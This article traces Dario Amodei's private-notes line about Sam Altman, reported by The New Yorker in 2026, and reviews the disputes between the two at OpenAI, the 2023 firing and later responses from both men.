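# "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself": the line from Dario Amodei's private notes

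## Where does the line come from?

"The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" comes from private notes that Dario Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI. "Sam" is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The line became public on 6 April 2026, when The New Yorker quoted it in "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic, one of its chief rivals. Readers in 2026 therefore saw the line as the head of one AI company judging the head of another, but Amodei seems to have written it while Altman was his boss.

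### The people and the 2023 firing

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Brockman is now its president, and Sutskever was its chief scientist for years. The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and the founding documents required the organisation to use it to benefit humanity.

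Amodei turned down OpenAI's first offer and joined only in 2016, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile from the American technology news site The Information. He ran OpenAI's safety work, later led the team that built the language model GPT-3, and rose to vice president of research. He also clashed often with Altman and Brockman, partly over who should run key projects. In late 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and five close colleagues, and the seven of them founded Anthropic.

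In November 2023, three years after that exit, OpenAI's board abruptly fired Altman. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Some 700 of 770 employees revolted, according to Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026), an Italian summary of the investigation, and Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back in less than five days, and nearly all the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The law firm WilmerHale then looked into the affair, but it delivered its findings only in spoken briefings. OpenAI published only a press release of about 800 words, Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*.

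Amodei had left OpenAI long before Altman was fired. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reported Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI after the firing. The merger could have brought Amodei back to lead OpenAI, but it never happened.

Sutskever had prepared the case against Altman that autumn, compiling about seventy pages on Altman and Brockman for the board from personnel documents and internal Slack messages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #16* that Sutskever was afraid enough of Altman to send the material as disappearing messages. One of the memos opens with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of", and the first item is "Lying", according to the business newsletter Tech Brew. The memos became known as the Ilya Memos and gained what Farrow and Marantz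 call "a legendary status in Silicon Valley", in a paragraph quoted in Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*. Farrow's interviewer at The Verge said that people passed the memos around but did not talk about them, a silence Farrow attributed mostly to cowardice.

### The passage around the line

Amodei's sentence comes from a passage by Farrow and Marantz about both Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes, which thezvi quotes at length. "Neither collection of documents contains a smoking gun," they write. They describe an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations, any one of which a reader might dismiss. For example, Altman allegedly promised one post to two people, gave conflicting accounts of who would take part in a live stream, and was less than honest about safety requirements. Sutskever concluded that a company where this happens is no place to create a safe AGI.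 Amodei's line appears right after the reporters say that he and Sutskever were never close friends but reached similar conclusions.

Farrow and Marantz present the sentence as Amodei's conclusion, without the reasoning that led him to it. They also don't say in that passage which of the two collections each of the three examples comes from. A reader could easily assume that the job offers and the live stream were Amodei's grievances, but they may be Sutskever's.

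Marantz and Farrow discussed their reporting with David Remnick, The New Yorker's editor, in WNYC Studios' radio interview *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Marantz argued that Sutskever's memos show a pattern that takes a very long article to lay out. If they had contained one simple, damning fact, he said, everyone would have heard it long ago. Farrow said he had never worked on a story quite this peculiar, and gave a deliberately trivial example. Altman apparently told colleagues that he was a champion table-tennis player, but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. (Altman says this was probably a joke.) The more serious allegations concern his financial interests and what he told directors about safety testing.

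Sutskever assembled his collection in 2023 for directors who had the power to act on it. Amodei's notes date back to his years at OpenAI, and he kept them private. Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* describes the two sets of concerns as separate but broadly aligned, and adds that the overlap is not evidence of wrongdoing. That seems a fair description of how The New Yorker uses the two collections.

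Farrow and Marantz also write that most of the people they interviewed shared Sutskever and Amodei's judgment, which they summarize as the view that Altman has "a relentless will to power". Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* quotes the sentence in full. The "will to power" phrase is the reporters' own, and it would be a mistake to read it into Amodei's line, in which he names Altman as the problem without specifying what it is about him.

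### The notes as documents

The reporters have not said how long the notes are. In a post on X on the day of publication, which IBTimes UK embeds, Farrow wrote that he had obtained "200+ pages of documents related to a close colleague", including extensive private material. The article refers to the notes and "the other documents related to him", in a paragraph that Pixel Envy quotes, so the notes are only part of those 200-odd pages. Tech Brew mistakenly gives more than 200 pages as the length of the notes alone.

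Amodei kept the notes over several years, according to Tom's Guide. The episodes that reporters have connected with them fall within his time at OpenAI, from 2016 to late 2020. These episodes include his efforts to protect a safety promise during Microsoft's 2019 investment and a confrontation with Altman some months later. One sentence in the article makes the end date less certain. Right after describing how Sutskever compiled his memos in 2023, Farrow and Marantz write, "Meanwhile, [Dario] Amodei was continuing to assemble notes." Read literally, this means Amodei was still adding to the notes three years after he left. "Meanwhile" is more likely a loose transition back to the earlier story, since Tech Brew also took the notes to date from his time at the company. The line therefore probably dates from before the end of 2020, but this isn't established.

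Weinberg's August 2026 profile in The Information, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, says that while at OpenAI, Amodei often wrote memos in his San Francisco apartment on a computer with no connection to Wi-Fi or any outside network. He then printed the memos and handed copies to colleagues, whereas others would have shared a Google document, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in 凤凰网's translation. He tended to be secretive in other ways too. His teams set many of their Slack channels and code repositories to private, although OpenAI's staff were used to seeing each other's work.

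The profile does not identify the notes as these printed memos, and the descriptions don't quite match, because colleagues received the memos while the notes were private. The two could still overlap. If some of the 200-odd pages began as printouts, other people had paper copies from the start, and Farrow and Marantz could have got them without Amodei's help.

It is not publicly known who supplied the notes. Farrow's word is "obtained", which would fit a leak by a former colleague or a handover by Amodei himself. The full text of the notes, the date of the sentence and the sentences around it are not public either. Without them, nobody outside a small circle can tell whether "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" was the last line of a long argument or something Amodei typed after a bad meeting.

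Two books published in 2025, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, had already covered the split between Amodei and Altman, but neither is the source of the line. Farrow praised both writers' work when he spoke to The Verge, but said that before his article there was still no definitive understanding of the "alleged proof points" behind the charge that Altman was dishonest, or of why they had stayed out of public view. The New Yorker article mainly added documents, including Amodei's notes.

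### How the reporters checked their material

Farrow and Marantz worked on the article for about eighteen months. It is about 16,000 words long, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They are usually said to have interviewed "more than 100 people", but Farrow told The Verge that the true number was well over a hundred and that he and Marantz had decided to play it down.

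They also interviewed Altman. Remnick said on the radio that they had done so six times, but Farrow corrected him and said it was more than a dozen, counting the final fact-check. Farrow says he spent many hours on the phone with Altman as the article neared completion. He says he left some things out as a result, either because Altman's argument persuaded him or because a true detail risked looking sensational. In an online discussion of the article, he also wrote that the first closing meeting took nearly eight hours, with deliberation over each sentence. The article includes Altman's denials and his statements that he did not remember next to many of the accusations, often in brackets.

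Some independent evidence suggests that the filter worked. Farrow told WNYC Studios that intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of them paid by Musk, were pushing dossiers about Altman's private life. He and Marantz spent months investigating the most lurid of those claims, found no evidence for them, and said so in print. Their willingness to check and reject a rival's claims is somewhat reassuring, because Amodei, who wrote one of the main exhibits, has since become a rival too. thezvi, who is scathing about Altman throughout his post, also thought the article was mostly fair, though he felt it tended to make things look suspicious and framed a few points as a "gotcha".

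None of this is specific to the notes. Neither Farrow nor Marantz explained how they authenticated them in the radio interview or the one with The Verge. The magazine's staff deliberate over each sentence, so they were presumably satisfied that the pages are genuine and the words are Amodei's. Checking a quotation against a document can't settle whether Amodei was right about Altman.

### How retelling changed the line

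Most outlets quoted the sentence correctly. Their mistakes were usually in describing how Amodei came to say it.

The worst case is *The Biggest Threat to OpenAI Might Be Sam Altman Himself*, Landes's article for the consumer technology site Gadget Review. Landes writes that Amodei "told investigators" the line, "according to internal memos", but Amodei wrote it in private notes. Landes may have meant "investigators" to cover two investigative reporters, but a reader who knows that a law firm examined Altman's conduct in 2023 and 2024 will naturally picture a witness giving evidence, which carries more weight than a private note. Landes also writes that former executives called Altman the company's "biggest threat", which goes further than Amodei's sentence.

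Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* changes the wording in its headline, which puts "The problem is Sam Altman" in quotation marks. Amodei is not known to have written that sentence. The opening paragraph gives the real line but attributes it with "says", and the article doesn't use the correct verb, "wrote", until further down. The present tense makes something he probably wrote in 2020 or earlier, before Anthropic existed, look like a new public attack by the head of a competitor.

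Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), published on the evening of 6 April, introduces a subtler confusion by implying that the directors also had Amodei's notes when they decided to fire Altman. It does not quote the line, but it refers to "memos compiled by OpenAI staffers", names Sutskever and Amodei as two of the compilers, and then reports that some board members saw "the documents" as proof that they could not trust Altman. Accounts of the firing mention only Sutskever's memos going to the board.

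## What happened between Amodei and Altman at OpenAI?

Amodei's first serious quarrels at OpenAI were with Greg Brockman, and Altman became his main target only later. Two detailed accounts cover those years besides the New Yorker investigation. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for a March 2026 article, which To Vima republished. Kevin Roose published his account in The Atlantic on 29 September 2026. He had interviewed more than 150 people for a book and obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese summary. The three accounts agree on most of the events, but they are probably less independent than they look, because few people witnessed these arguments and many of those who did later joined Anthropic.

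### The countries plan

In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, was losing patience with it. He had Brockman and Ilya Sutskever draw up a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions, and 10% to 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

That autumn, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested in a presentation to OpenAI's leaders that the nonprofit could coordinate AI companies, and eventually work with the US government towards some kind of international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting.

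Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told The New Yorker that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which each government would pay for fear of being left out while its rivals paid. Clark said this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous", as quoted by thezvi. In *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, another Chinese summary, 龙 writes that Roose's sources trace the plan to Brockman and Sutskever together. The two men reportedly reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies on national security grounds, so OpenAI might as well sell it to them first and use the money.

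In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object that the plan would worsen an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. This email is among the best evidence for any of the episodes because it dates from the time of the quarrel. Whatever his motives are now, Amodei had this grievance before he became a competitor.

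OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. It similarly told The New Yorker that the talk had been about frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Brockman says he was not serious. The dispute is partly about words, since an international partnership with paying members could also be described as a sale. But the idea seems to have gone beyond brainstorming, since executives discussed it with at least one potential donor and several employees talked about quitting over it.

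The accounts also differ on how the plan ended. Farrow and Marantz write that OpenAI dropped it within weeks, after the talk of resignations. A colleague named Hedley told them that the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. In both summaries of Roose's article, OpenAI shelved the plan when Microsoft invested in 2019. Perhaps the staff forced OpenAI to drop the plan, and Microsoft's money then removed any reason to revive it.

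Altman has only a small part in all this, and in an exchange in the New Yorker investigation in which Brockman allegedly replied that he wanted "money and power". Brockman disputes this. Even if he said it, the remark is hard to judge without knowing his tone or what led up to it.

### Altman's two promises

Musk left OpenAI in early 2018 and Altman took charge. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman and Amodei agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the firings. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Brockman later told Amodei, in a meeting about reporting lines, that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

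This is the best-corroborated of Amodei's complaints about Altman. All three parties to the second promise confirmed to The New Yorker that it existed, although Altman disputes the magazine's description of it as a deal for the chief executive's title, and Brockman calls it informal and "purely altruistic". The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, but Amodei had stayed on the understanding that two particular men would not run the company, and Altman had given those same men a say over who ran it.

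In 2018, Sutskever was one of the people Amodei wanted to keep out of power, which complicates the New Yorker investigation's pairing of the two. If they later came to the same view of Altman, it wasn't because they had been allies all along.

### The Microsoft deal

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Amodei's chief worry was the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any other safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project. The clause was meant to avoid a race in which laboratories close to AGI cut back on safety for fear of coming second.

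Such a promise is hard to keep, because OpenAI would have to stop competing just when winning looked most valuable. 龙 explains that the likeliest way to keep it was for the other project to acquire OpenAI. If Microsoft could veto a merger, OpenAI would need permission from an investor that stood to lose a great deal by giving it. OpenAI could still have halted its own work or lent the other project its researchers, but a veto would have let Microsoft decide whether OpenAI could keep the main part of the promise.

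According to the New Yorker investigation, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top. Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he said of it later. When he took the matter to Altman, Altman told him there was no such provision. Amodei then showed him the passage and read it out loud, and in the end he had to get a colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there.

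Altman says he does not remember this. thezvi, who quotes the passage, pointedly corrects it to say that Altman *claims* not to remember.

According to Tech Brew, the notes show how Amodei fought for the clause. The account of the confrontation appears to rest largely on his word, though the colleague who confirmed the provision could presumably support or contradict it. If the confrontation happened as described, Altman may have denied the provision by mistake rather than lied. Lawyers change contracts late, and he may not have read the latest draft or understood what the provision did. Even so, he had agreed to Amodei's first demand and then failed to make sure the contract respected it.

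Roose gives a different account. As 龙 summarizes it, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, and Altman told him that Microsoft would not accept this. Amodei became convinced that Altman had either conceded the point to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied about it. In 凤凰网's slightly different summary, Altman promised to handle the matter, did not get it into the contract and let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman again says he doesn't remember the dispute.

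In both the New Yorker and Atlantic versions, Amodei asked for protection against a veto, did not get it and blamed Altman. The versions differ on what the lie was. In Farrow and Marantz's account, it was about the text of the contract, which anyone with a copy could check, while in Roose's it was about what Altman had told Microsoft, which only the negotiators would know. Both could be true if Altman first denied that the provision existed and then, once a colleague had confirmed it, blamed Microsoft. But neither summary of Roose's account mentions Amodei reading the provision aloud, which is odd for such a memorable scene.

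The complaint was in print before either article. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao lists Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal" among the things that alarmed Amodei. Hao does not mention a veto there, so the passage supports the general complaint but not the details.

Altman had his own reasons to be impatient. Amodei's safety team feared that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet begun to train, might reach the level of AGI, and this worry delayed Microsoft's investment by months, according to The Information's profile as translated by 凤凰网. GPT-3 did not reach that level, and the delay must have looked like a very expensive precaution to someone trying to keep the laboratory funded.

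Amodei didn't break with Altman over the deal. Later in 2019 he asked for a promotion to vice president of research, and Altman agreed. In a November email to the board, quoted by Hagey and Jin, Altman wrote that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Amodei probably wrote the line after the promotion. Seeking a job under Altman would be strange if he had already decided that the problem with OpenAI was "Sam himself", unless he thought he could restrain Altman better from a higher position.

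### The accusation of a coup

A few months after that email, Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room. According to the notes, he accused them of plotting a coup and named a senior executive as his source. Daniela "lost it", in the words of the notes, and fetched the executive, who denied saying anything like that. According to a person briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied making the accusation, saying, "I didn't even say that," and Daniela answered, "You just said that."

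Altman told The New Yorker that this was not quite his recollection, and that he had accused the siblings only of "political behavior".

Hagey and Jin describe the same scene, including the executive's denial and Altman's retreat, and add that the Amodeis began shouting at him. In their version, however, the alleged plot was to encourage colleagues to send the board negative feedback about Altman. This is less than a coup but more than "political behavior", and it makes Altman's recollection easier to believe on this point. It doesn't help him with the more damaging part of the story, in which he cited a source who did not back him up and then denied what he had just said.

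Altman had some reason for his suspicion, whether or not it was correct. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board, which gave the Amodeis an unusually direct way to reach the directors. Relations then got worse. In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another, and Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

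### The GPT-3 access lists

In 2020 OpenAI began letting selected outside customers try GPT-3 before its wider release. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers were approved, and Altman sent him a list. According to 龙's summary of Roose, Amodei says he later found a second, longer list of approved customers that Altman had not mentioned. 凤凰网 adds that Amodei suspected management had bypassed the safety review to get the product to market.

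Neither summary includes a reply from Altman to this charge. One list may have been out of date, or two teams may have kept separate ones. To rule out these explanations, one would need to know when each list was made and whether Altman had seen the longer one. The episode matters mostly because Amodei added it to a record he had begun keeping of occasions when he believed Altman had misled him. People who keep such a record tend to add ambiguous cases to it.

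The same summaries mention a quarrel over Altman's wish to give the musician Kanye West early access to GPT-3. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award, and Clark blocked the invitation. The disagreement was about judgement, and nobody seems to have accused Altman of deceiving anyone.

### The departure

For some time, Amodei had been thinking about leaving OpenAI. In 2019 he wrote to colleagues that the company's progress on safety might be temporary and could give way to commercial pressure, and he considered moving to DeepMind, a rival lab. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked with him, suggested that they start their own company instead.

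During 2020 the seven future founders of Anthropic set up a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Amodei gave Altman a set of conditions for staying. In Roose's account, the crucial one was that the safety team should have a veto over new product releases, and Amodei expected a refusal but hoped to force a compromise. Hagey and Jin report different terms. They write that when Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

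Altman would not meet the conditions, and the two sides negotiated what the group called "The Divorce". The departing staff could recruit from OpenAI for a few weeks, but not for a year after that. They could take some internal research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public.

In December 2020 Amodei announced the resignations at an online meeting of the whole company. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, and the screens of all seven went black. OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack, and locked their laptops remotely.

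### A contest over control

In *Gods and Demons*, Hao attributes the split mainly to a disagreement about catastrophe: Amodei took very seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation, and thought Altman and the other executives did not. Hao says this is why he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as "alarming, immoral behavior" rather than normal manoeuvring by a Silicon Valley executive. Hagey's 2026 article with Jin also reports the founders' concerns about safety, but gives much more space to "power and credit".

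Plenty of evidence supports that second emphasis. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence was essentially a matter of scale, and he later led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. His team also worked out the scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow. Hao notes that this research began as safety work, and that many people who worried about catastrophe came to feel that Altman was twisting their work to serve the opposite purpose. They had helped build OpenAI's most valuable technology and thought they should have more say in its use.

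Some of the quarrels were also about status. Amodei complained that Altman downplayed his role. He was annoyed when Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast, because he felt he had contributed more to it. In 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were about to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him.

Colleagues found Amodei hard to argue with. One recalled that he would declare a course of action morally right on safety grounds, which ended the discussion and infuriated people on other teams, 龙 writes. 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026) reports that former co-workers interviewed by The New York Times called him extremely stubborn and said he sometimes went to the office library after an argument to calm down with YouTube videos. A person who spoke with Amodei at the time explained his temper more sympathetically, telling Roose that if Amodei did not throw a fit, Altman would do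 something crazy within 24 hours.

Amodei's final demands fit either reading. A veto over product releases is a safety measure, but it is also a large transfer of power. If he had good reason to distrust Altman, taking decisions out of Altman's hands was the obvious remedy. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a long memo contrasting "market" companies such as OpenAI, which hope to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies devoted to safety research and the wider effects of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, so he did disagree with OpenAI about what kind of company to build.

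The earlier fight over the GPT project is harder to explain as a matter of safety. Brockman wanted to work on the project, Amodei wanted to keep him off it, and Altman lobbied for Brockman. Daniela, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Amodei then told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. This mortified Radford, who felt the executives were using him in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman gave in, and Brockman stayed off the project.

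## What have Amodei, Altman and others said since?

As far as is known, nobody has publicly called the notes a forgery, and neither Amodei nor Altman has publicly confirmed that they are real. Amodei has repeated much of the judgement in them without mentioning them. Altman has disputed some of the events and says he doesn't remember others. Two of their former colleagues have testified that Altman did not always tell the truth, which supports Amodei's opinion but doesn't show that the notes are real.

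### Amodei on why he left

Anthropic has not commented on the notes either, as far as is known, and Amodei declined to be interviewed for a New York Times profile in November 2026, according to 凤凰网. One word in the New Yorker investigation hints that he cooperated with it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz use "recalled" for his remark about the betrayal of the charter, a verb reporters normally use for something a person has told them. If he did speak to them, he had a chance to disown the notes, and they would presumably have printed a denial.

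Kevin Roose's account in The Atlantic, as 龙 summarizes it, also mentions Amodei's record of times when he felt misled. This modestly supports the existence of the notes, though Roose may have had some of the same sources.

Amodei gave his plainest public explanation of the split to Emily Chang of Bloomberg, who interviewed him and his sister Daniela for *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (Chang, 2026), released on 10 June. A week later Bloomberg put out a three-minute clip, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (Bloomberg Originals, 2026). It begins with a summit in India that February, where Narendra Modi asked the AI executives on stage to hold hands for a photograph. Amodei and Altman bumped elbows instead, which Amodei blamed on the summit being disorganised. When Chang said that he didn't like Altman, he did not contradict her. He said that some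 players in the industry were more trustworthy than others, and that the trustworthy ones should get together and leave the rest little choice but to adopt the same standards.

Chang also asked what had happened at OpenAI. Amodei said he and his colleagues had certainly disagreed with the company about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", and noted that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it becomes very hard to stay when you feel that people are not honest and that "their values are not what they say they are", and see "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". He saw no point in arguing with someone he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share.

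Amodei said the safety disagreements were real and that he could have lived with them if he had trusted the people on the other side, so "he left over trust, not safety" is not an accurate summary. The distrust he describes is also partly about safety. OpenAI had promised to put humanity's interests first, and an employee who stops believing that its leaders mean this has lost confidence in every safety commitment they make. In the quarrel over Microsoft's veto, for example, Amodei objected both to the provision itself and to what he saw as Altman's dishonesty about it.

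Amodei was less personal in the interview than in the notes. He did not name Altman in his answer about leaving, and used "someone", "they" and "the company". Chang did not mention the notes in the clip. Digital Today reported his remarks alongside the New Yorker's account of the notes, but Amodei did not make that connection himself.

Roose describes Amodei's opinion more bluntly and includes Brockman, whom the famous sentence doesn't mention. He writes that Amodei came to see Altman as a two-faced manipulator and Brockman as power-hungry and reckless.

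### How Altman and OpenAI replied

Farrow told The Verge that, while he was still preparing the article, Altman attributed the complaints about his honesty to a tendency to please people and an aversion to conflict. Altman acknowledged that this had caused problems, particularly earlier in his career, and said he had moved past it, at least to some extent. Farrow also quoted a prominent investor who doubted this, and who thought that nobody had taken Altman "out behind the woodshed" after his return in 2023 and that the trait now looked stable.

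This is a partial concession about how Altman behaved, but it gives a different reason for his behavior. That reason fits well with his two promises about OpenAI's leadership in 2018, since someone who couldn't bear to refuse anybody might make both. It fits less well with his alleged denial of Microsoft's veto. Aversion to conflict might explain the denial, but the statement would still have been false.

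At 3:45 a.m. on Friday 10 April, four days after the article came out, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. That afternoon Altman published a blog post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that someone had warned him it made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI. He had brushed the warning aside, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

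The same post contains Altman's most direct public apology. He wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse, which had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI", or of how he had handled the conflict with the previous board. He called himself a flawed person and apologized to people he had hurt, without naming them. In the passages TheWrap reproduces, he did not call the notes false or misquoted, and he isn't known to have done so elsewhere.

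OpenAI isn't known to have questioned the notes either, though it was willing to argue about other documents. Citing notes from the time, Farrow and Marantz report that Holden Karnofsky, Amodei's brother-in-law, voted as a director against OpenAI's change to a capped-profit structure, in which a nonprofit would own a company with limited returns for investors. The official record lists him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. According to thezvi's excerpt, OpenAI replied that several employees remembered an abstention, and it supplied the minutes. Since OpenAI responded to those notes with a document of its own, it would probably have said so if it thought Amodei's notes were fake. But it had little need to, because Altman can accept that Amodei wrote the notes and still maintain that Amodei was wrong.

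OpenAI also attacked Anthropic on other grounds. That same month its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports the memo below a column on Altman's post. The column argues that his plea to tone down the rhetoric is unconvincing after a decade of warnings about AI from him and his fellow executives. The columnist discloses that his own fiancé works at Anthropic.

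### Was the article fair?

Farrow has been gentler about Altman in interviews than the article's reputation would suggest. He told WNYC Studios that he did not come away thinking of Altman as a villain. He thinks Altman often believes what he is saying in the moment, and that the explanation about conflict aversion is "very likely real". He considers the article fair and "even generous" to Altman. He is hardly a neutral judge of the article's fairness, but his opinion of Altman matters because he has read the notes and still rejects the harshest interpretation of Altman.

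Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the article was mostly fair, if slanted towards suspicion. His view is more useful than that of many AI commentators. He says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid bias. He also thinks Altman's account of the break with Elon Musk is more accurate than Musk's, so he doesn't automatically side with Altman's accusers. He mentions one outside objection to the article, from Paul Graham, who disputes its account of how Altman left the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Mowshowitz thinks Graham's denial doesn't contradict the article.

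NonZero Newsletter describes the article as full of anonymous testimony to Altman's duplicity. That is a reasonable caution about much of the article, but it doesn't apply to Amodei's sentence, which is attributed to him by name, though he may never have meant to publish it. The Decoder says that many of the most critical details came from Altman himself.

### The notes and the Musk trial

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seemed the obvious place for the notes to surface. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Sutskever, the former technology chief Mira Murati and the former director Helen Toner. Private notes in which a former vice president concluded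 that Altman was the problem would have been very useful to them.

The notes do not seem to have come up at the trial, and Amodei does not seem to have testified. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that the witnesses in the first two weeks included Musk, Brockman, Murati and the AI scholar Stuart Russell. The court released a great many exhibits, so a page of the notes could have gone unnoticed. Brockman's was the private writing that attracted notice, and The Verge (2026) mentions entries from his diary among the documents the case made public. The diary is easy to confuse with Amodei's notes, but Brockman is one of the men Amodei was writing about.

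The trial produced sworn testimony about Altman's honesty. Sutskever confirmed on 11 May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, Reuters reported. Murati said in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

### Amodei as a rival

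The case for discounting the line begins with its author's job. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers, researchers and investors, and it gains when people distrust Altman. Amodei's dislike of him is well known even inside Anthropic, where some staff joke that their chief executive has "Sama derangement syndrome", according to 凤凰网's translation of The Information's profile. ("Sama" is Altman's online handle.)

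Dario Amodei once stood to gain more directly, through a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever described the talks in a pre-trial deposition, published on the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said Toner told the other directors about the proposal on the weekend after the board fired Altman in November 2023, but he did not know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board, where Anthropic's side was keen but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive, probably Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once.

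OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked the questions and seemed to be suggesting that the board had leaned towards Anthropic before it removed Altman. She had Sutskever confirm that Toner had published an article praising Anthropic a month before the firing. She also asked about Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation associated with Karnofsky. Sutskever thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, but he had heard only speculation that Anthropic had contacted board members that month.

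Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would remove Anthropic from federal systems, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Within hours, Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei sent his staff a message, leaked in March, that called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He also wrote that Anthropic, unlike Altman, had not given Trump "dictator-style praise", according to The Information. In *Dario's big leak*, Heath (2026) saw a "clear, abject disdain" for Altman in the message.

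Amodei apologised on 5 March for the tone of the message. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, he said that he had written it on a difficult day and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". This may be the best reason to be wary of the line in the notes. By his own account, what he writes about Altman in private is not always what he thinks after a few days' reflection, and the line may date from a day just as bad. But he again accused OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty in June, on camera and with no such crisis that day, so the opinion has lasted, whether or not he would still stand by the wording.

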